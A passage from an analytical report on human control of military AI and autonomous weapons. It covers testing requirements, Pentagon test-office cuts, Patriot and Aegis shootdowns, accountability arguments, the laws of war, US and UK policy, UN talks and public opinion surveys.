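NATO researchers have tried to make human control measurable in such tests. Boardman and McNeish expect projects to fill in the blanks in NATO's draft requirements, and to check many of the requirements through live or simulated trials with users. For example, to set the time a crew needs to reject a false track, testers could present one to 20 trained crews. If half reject it within 25 seconds and the slowest takes 70, a 25-second limit would be too short for half the crews. The project could allow 70 seconds, or improve the display until the slow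 crews speed up. If a real missile would arrive in 15 seconds, the crew can't provide this check, and someone has to provide it earlier.

The researchers' final report lists 17 methods for ensuring control, from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness, according to Nordic Defence Sector. It offers no universal solution, and in its summary of a NATO symposium, NATO STO, the alliance's science organisation, still calls for robust ways to evaluate human control. Averaging the six dimensions into a single score would be misleading, because an operator with complete freedom and excellent understanding but no time would score well despite having no control.

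### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The US armed services run their own operational tests. An independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the important ones and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46, and said this would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

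GAO examined the effects a year later. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, though the number had risen to 45 by September 2025. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in one year, after staying roughly level for years. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. But the remaining staff told GAO that they now covered more weapons, often outside their fields, and lacked expertise in electronic warfare. They also oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects being fast-tracked to the field.

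GAO concluded that weapons with undocumented faults were more likely to reach troops, though it had no confirmed case. The absence of confirmed cases is only slightly reassuring so soon after the cuts, because such faults can take years to cause an accident and fewer people are now looking for them.

The office has also taken its reports off the public internet, including some that had been there for years, and readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable, since current models are very good at combining scattered findings, but it justifies withholding new details more than removing old reports that adversaries could have copied long ago. Two members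 of Congress have demanded an explanation, and critics see the removal as an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

Hegseth has a serious argument for moving faster. He said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", and soldiers who wait years for a perfectly tested weapon may die without it. Early fielding also brings in users' complaints sooner, but how far those complaints can replace testing depends on the kind of fault.

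### Faults that users report

Ukraine relies heavily on such complaints. Drone pilots message the makers directly, engineers visit units near the front, and software changes can follow within days or weeks. Units also earn points for confirmed strikes and can spend them on the drones they choose, so makers that ignore their users lose orders.

User reports work well for finding common faults that do little harm. A unit that loses nearly six drones for every hit will have many failures to report within a week. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft in 20,500 flights, and users would mostly discover such a rare fault only when it killed someone. Deliberate testing is the better way to look for rare and lethal faults. Pilots also notice when a drone misses, but they may never learn that it hit the wrong person, and bystanders have no contact with the maker to report it.

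Sometimes users' improvised fixes lead to a better design. After the 2003 shootdowns, some Patriot units routinely put their launchers on standby because they wanted a second look before the system fired. This use of the setting was risky and had already contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Engineers then added a mode called Weapon Safe, in which the operator must explicitly agree to each engagement. The new mode met the crews' need without the double meaning of "ready".

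The Navy responded to the Gettysburg shootdown with $55 million of corrections to Aegis and 15 training initiatives led by its surface warfare development centre, according to The War Zone. A strike group official told the investigation that he wanted more than two days of joint sailing, and that they had never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else, according to *Five minutes of chaos*.

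The Navy has not published what most of the initiatives involve or whether crews now do better. DOT&E reports that operational testing still shows problems with hardware reliability and software stability in the Aegis display system and radar, and the Navy expects to complete follow-on tests of the affected versions in fiscal year 2027. The Navy could check the training convincingly by giving watch teams a simulated IFF failure during a jet recovery, without warning them, and counting how many hold fire.

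### Can operators rescue a bad design?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that design is the main place to control a weapon. He writes that a badly built system "cannot be rescued reliably by real-time human oversight". He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may be carrying explosives and must judge each white van by its movements, timing and surroundings. If those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, he says, a model can learn them too. If they aren't, a tired and frightened soldier's intuition is a poor basis for killing someone. He says leaders should decide beforehand, as a matter of policy, how to weigh missed threats against dead civilians.

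One of the three crews that faced the MCAS fault described above saved the aircraft. That fits Santoro's claim, which is qualified by the word "reliably", but it is also a good reason to keep the switch that crew used. The officers who recognised false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980 also rescued faulty systems, and they could do so because they had other sensors to consult.

Santoro restricts his claim to operators who are under extreme time pressure and know no more than the system does, and for them he is probably right. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no data link to headquarters and a computer with badly chosen criteria, so telling them to exercise judgment would have achieved little. But his argument about the van leaves out a soldier who can telephone the village and ask whose van it is. He could rightly answer that giving the soldier a telephone and time to use it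 is a design choice, but this makes his claim less striking, because good design then includes making live oversight work.

He would keep operators as monitors who watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. This is useful but slow. Suppose a fault raises the share of wrongful engagements to 10%, and a monitor needs to see three before stopping the system. That takes 30 engagements on average, and by then three attacks have hit the wrong target. The monitor also has to learn that they were wrong, which may take days after an air strike. For a planned strike on a building, checking the individual target beforehand is still worth the time.

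### When the battlefield changes

Control through design is weakest when the design no longer suits how the system is used in war. The Army built Patriot to shoot down aircraft, but has used it mainly against ballistic missiles since 1991. Its automation grew and its crews' work changed gradually over 25 years, so there was never an obvious time to stop and redesign their jobs.

Boardman and McNeish want forces to reassess human control whenever the operating environment changes radically, and to review performance after engineers retrain a model. They accept that this may mean redesigning and testing a system in the field during an operation, which they call challenging but necessary. Forces can easily automate part of the testing by keeping a library of recorded contacts and running every new version of the software against it, which takes minutes. Testing the crew takes longer and is still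 necessary even when the software's score improves.

Suppose the old version of a classifier makes 20 errors in 1,000 contacts, and the crew, which knows its usual mistakes, catches 60% of them. Eight errors get through. The new version makes only ten errors, but eight are of a kind the crew has never seen, and the crew catches just 10% of those. On average, 0.8 of the two familiar errors and 7.2 of the eight unfamiliar ones get through. The total is again eight, even though the new version makes half as many errors. Once the crew has learned the new errors as well as it knew the old ones, four will get through.

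If the enemy's new camouflage has made the old software useless, the commander can't wait for the crew to practise with the update before installing it. He can install it and, until they have practised, require confirmation from a second source before anyone fires on a contact that only the new version classifies as hostile.

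## Responsibility, law and policy

A commander who installs an update before his crew has practised with it decides how much risk other people will face, and he may have to justify that decision later. Better software could greatly reduce that risk, but he would still be responsible for the decision.

### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose two targeting systems each kill a harmless family once in 1,000 strikes. In the first system an officer examines every target and decides whether to strike, while in the second nobody does. Many people would still prefer the system with the officer, even though the two are equally accurate.

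People should remain responsible for military strikes partly because nobody can undo a death. Survivors can still get an explanation, compensation or the punishment of whoever was at fault, but only if a person or institution made the decision. A strike can also have consequences far beyond its target. For example, sinking the wrong ship might bring a neutral country into the war, and voters entrust such risks to people they can remove from office.

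Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, went further in 2013 and argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, because they have no morality and are not mortal themselves. This argument is less convincing than the point about survivors, because an artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider the people it kills either.

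Accountability doesn't justify an unlimited number of deaths. If a system controlled by an officer killed two families per 1,000 strikes and an automatic one killed one, requiring the officer would mean one more family killed every 1,000 strikes. That difference might shrink over time, because people who must answer for errors have a reason to look for their causes. The need for accountability also doesn't determine when a person has to decide, since a commander who sets a drone's area and time limits can answer for a death too.

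### What a commander must know to attack lawfully

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Three duties matter most for targeting.

| Duty | What it requires | What the commander needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objects | What the target is now, and when someone last checked |
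| Proportionality | Don't attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Who is likely to be nearby, what the weapon will do to them, and what the strike will achieve |
| Precaution | Do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful | What other checks are possible, and whether another weapon or time of day would be safer |

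The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the main duties of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as binding custom. Operators have duties too. An operator who sees children in the target area can't simply rely on the commander's order. A weapon has no legal duties, so people have to make sure that its use is lawful.

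The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This protects commanders who make honest mistakes, but investigators must still ask what a commander could have found out. Commanders are expected to make the checks that are feasible in the circumstances. A ship's captain with a missile thirty seconds away can check very little, while a staff that has had a building on file for years can check a lot.

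Under the protocol, if there is doubt about whether a school is being used for military purposes, the attacker must presume that it isn't. But the presumption helps only if someone has a doubt. The database entry for the Minab school listed it as a military facility, so a reviewer who read only that entry had no reason to apply the presumption.

Proportionality is probably the hardest duty to delegate to software. A program may correctly estimate that destroying a missile launcher will kill four civilians. Whether those deaths would be excessive depends on what the launcher would otherwise do, and the answer changes if its crew has run out of missiles or a ceasefire starts at midnight.

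In 2014, David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission that doubted autonomous weapons could meet the duties of distinction and proportionality. According to Vesti.bg, he has since told The Guardian that current AI can weigh whether a target is legitimate and whether civilians will die. He still wants people to design the moral framework and supervise the system. By contrast, experts cited in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) say people should never hand over the decision about how much civilian harm is acceptable.

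Omand is probably right that a current model could apply a standard people had spelled out, perhaps more consistently than a tired officer. But the law gives no number for "excessive". Someone has to choose the standard and should be able to defend it.

### Can a killing have nobody responsible for it?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in his 2007 article "Killer Robots" that using fully autonomous weapons would be wrong because nobody could fairly be blamed for what the weapons did. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime.

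Sparrow considered who might be responsible:

- The programmers may have warned the military that the aircraft could choose badly. If it learns from experience, they also can't predict everything it will do.
- The commander sent it into battle but didn't choose this target. The more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame him.
- The machine can't be punished in any meaningful way, because it can't suffer.

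He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. If he is right on all these points, no army should use such a weapon.

The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for taking a risk he knew about. Suppose he launches 200 weapons and knows each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong people. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 87%, and the expected number is two. He could not have predicted which launches would go wrong, but he chose to accept about two wrongful attacks. If he launched the weapons without asking for their error rate, he is also responsible for not asking.

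This reply works well for the weapons in use today. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia apparently chose its exact target by itself, but people had sent it to a petrol station. Sparrow's argument is stronger for a weapon that carries out a broad mission on its own for months, because its commander would know much less about what he was authorising.

The reply also works better in ethics than in criminal law. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. A commander who accepted a 1% risk may have done something wrong without committing a crime. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but a machine can't commit a crime, so it is unclear whether that rule helps.

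States are responsible for unlawful acts by their armed forces even when no individual is guilty. In a 2016 article, "War Torts", the law professor Rebecca Crootof went further and argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the laws of war even if nobody acted with criminal intent. Victims could then claim compensation without having to find a guilty officer, but state liability would do less to deter an individual commander who doesn't expect to pay.

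Human approval doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for a death either, as the aftermath of the Minab strike suggests.

### When the nearest operator gets the blame

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for an accident, and so protect the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

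Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand without understanding how the plane was behaving. They made serious mistakes, but because of automation, they had also had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

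An Army board wanted the Patriot tactical director reprimanded over the loss of the F/A-18. He is also a fairly good example, because other people had chosen the arrangement that made his order dangerous. The captain of the Gettysburg is a weaker example, because he had real authority and knew about some of the faults. Elish's cases can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly, and a careless operator could use her argument as an excuse.

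Her warning weakens one answer to Sparrow, which is to require a person to approve every attack. If Christo, the man in the Airwars story, was harmless, investigators could learn from the log that the analyst confirmed his score, but not who set the threshold and the time limit. A fair inquiry would also need records of those decisions.

### Human judgment and human control

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's rules on autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government said that "appropriate" is flexible and that human judgment doesn't have to mean manual control. People can exercise it when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some supervised defences against sudden attacks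 are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case.

Campaigners generally prefer "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) credits the British organisation Article 36 with introducing the term in 2013. It still has no agreed definition and is not part of the laws of war. The US government has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous, though the government's own term, "appropriate", is also imprecise.

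The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which Liu and Xu summarise as requiring that people act through a process that responds to reasons and that is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. If a barracks becomes a school, the system should stop treating it as a target.
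- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person, in design or use, who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A missile defence system could meet both without such approval if it reliably spared airliners and its commander understood its limits. A system can also fail both even if a person approves every attack. At Minab, the site stayed on the target list even though an analyst had noted that it had changed, which is a failure of tracking. If staff wrongly believed that Maven would flag outdated intelligence, they didn't understand the system well enough, though someone else in the chain may have.

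The tracking condition is hard to test, because nobody can list every fact that might matter. It is also unclear whose reasons count when a commander's aims conflict with the law. Some military writers prefer the term "meaningful human command", but that also leaves open how much the commander has to know.

An officer who had to approve 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have 43 seconds to check each one. The directive would not necessarily forbid this pace, partly because it governs weapons and contains much less about software that only recommends targets. The officer would still have to obey the laws of war, but could argue that the staff had exercised the appropriate judgment earlier.

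Meaningful human control would demand more, at least on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account. The officer could rely on the staff's checks, but would need to know who had verified each target and when, and what the software had not checked. New evidence of civilian use would have to reach someone in time for them to remove the target. If the officer couldn't establish this for 300 of the 1,000 targets, they should hold those back and approve the rest.

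### What an approval button proves

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that examines human rights but doesn't write laws, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button does not prove that a person is in control, and Oliverio reports that witnesses doubted whether human approval is enough. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists four other witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Massachusetts. None of the five represented the Pentagon, so the hearing did not test their argument against the military's own account.

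The argument is sound, but it leaves open how to prove that officers control the targeting. A low rejection rate is not enough to tell, because officers who approve 998 of 1,000 targets may have a very accurate list or may not be reading it. Airport security services test their screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. A headquarters could similarly add 20 invalid targets to a list during an exercise and count how many the officers remove. If they removed only two, their approval would not be a reliable check.

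### The military case against strict rules

Armed forces have good reasons to resist a rule that a person must approve every attack. A crew may have no time to approve each interception when dozens of missiles are arriving, and a drone with a jammed link can't receive approval. Britain's defence readiness minister, Luke Pollard, says autonomous weapons can also reduce the risk to a force's own personnel and operate where an enemy denies access, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

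Another worry is that only one side would obey a requirement for human control. A British official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", as Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports. Compliance would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones may differ only in whether their software waits for human approval, and an update could quickly change that.

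An enemy's disregard for a rule is not enough to justify dropping it, since states may not attack civilians just because the other side does. The practical question is how much military advantage a state loses by requiring human approval for each kind of attack. If an interceptor has to wait for approval, the incoming weapon may destroy a city block. A state that waits for approval to strike a warehouse that nobody has inspected since last year may lose almost no advantage.

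### American policy in December 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force. It treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than using imperfect AI, and orders the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to drop its restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute went to court.

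Allowing "any lawful use" of AI gives the military wide latitude. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in targeting. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" about killing. That may describe current practice, but the practice rests largely on policy, which the Pentagon can change.

In June the US president ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists reliable and controllable systems among the order's aims. The Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons. On 16 September Oliverio still cited the 2023 directive as the rule, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the update since.

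According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide any. On 30 September, Hegseth ordered preparations for a command dedicated to autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Pentagon must have a plan for establishing the command by October 2027.

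### Britain's debate over approval

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence also says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon. POST (2026), which briefs Parliament on science, describes British policy as "meaningful human control", but the ministry's phrase is closer to the flexible American one.

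The ministry began reviewing its rules in February 2026 because it thought they were outdated, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. In May the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said that Britain needed to be able to take the person out of the process when necessary. Ot.gr reports that he meant exceptional cases and saw no conflict with existing policy. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, warned that such a change would put significant pressure on the legal rules that protect civilians and assign responsibility.

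Other official documents still assume that a person makes the decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which sets out for companies what the ministry wants from a planned targeting network, has the slogan "Assume automation; prove trust". It also states that people must stay in the loop and that AI should support their decisions without making them. It calls for audit trails that nobody can alter, which could be more useful than the slogan because they could show whether an officer spent 20 minutes or 20 seconds on a target.

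Britain has since changed prime minister. The new government signed military AI partnerships with Ukraine and the United States, and the country plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). Pollard says people must remain responsible and weapons that select and engage targets must provide for human involvement. He does not say a person must approve each target, so the question Carns raised remains open.

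### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

A UN review conference in Geneva that discussed autonomous weapons ended on the morning of 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks. It lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, although Ukraine relies on drones that finish attacks without human control.

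The conference agreed that government experts should draft an instrument within two years and recommend whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The agreement is progress because the talks had never before led to a decision to draft an instrument, but the same countries can block a binding one in 2028.

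The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. This proposal would probably forbid the drones reportedly set to kill everything they detected near Chasiv Yar. It could still allow interceptors that shoot down missiles, which answers part of the military objection. But it would not have stopped the strike on Minab, because a Tomahawk sent to coordinates people approved is not an autonomous weapon.

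In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, though a state can vote for a resolution without giving up a weapon. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as others did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That treaty has greatly reduced the use of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states moved to leave because they feared a Russian attack.

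### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The uses differed in whether they were lethal and how much the machine decided. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

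In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who saw AI as beneficial were much more likely to support its military use. This belief predicted support better than a moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions, which mattered mainly for fully autonomous killing. People who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive. The researchers suggest that some of these people may see military AI as a strategic necessity, but the survey can't establish the reason.

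The interviews took place in January 2026, before the war in Iran and the strike on the school, so attitudes may have changed. The questions also treated a person in the loop as a single category. A government could ease much of the public's concern by having a person approve each target, even if that person had only 43 seconds to do so.
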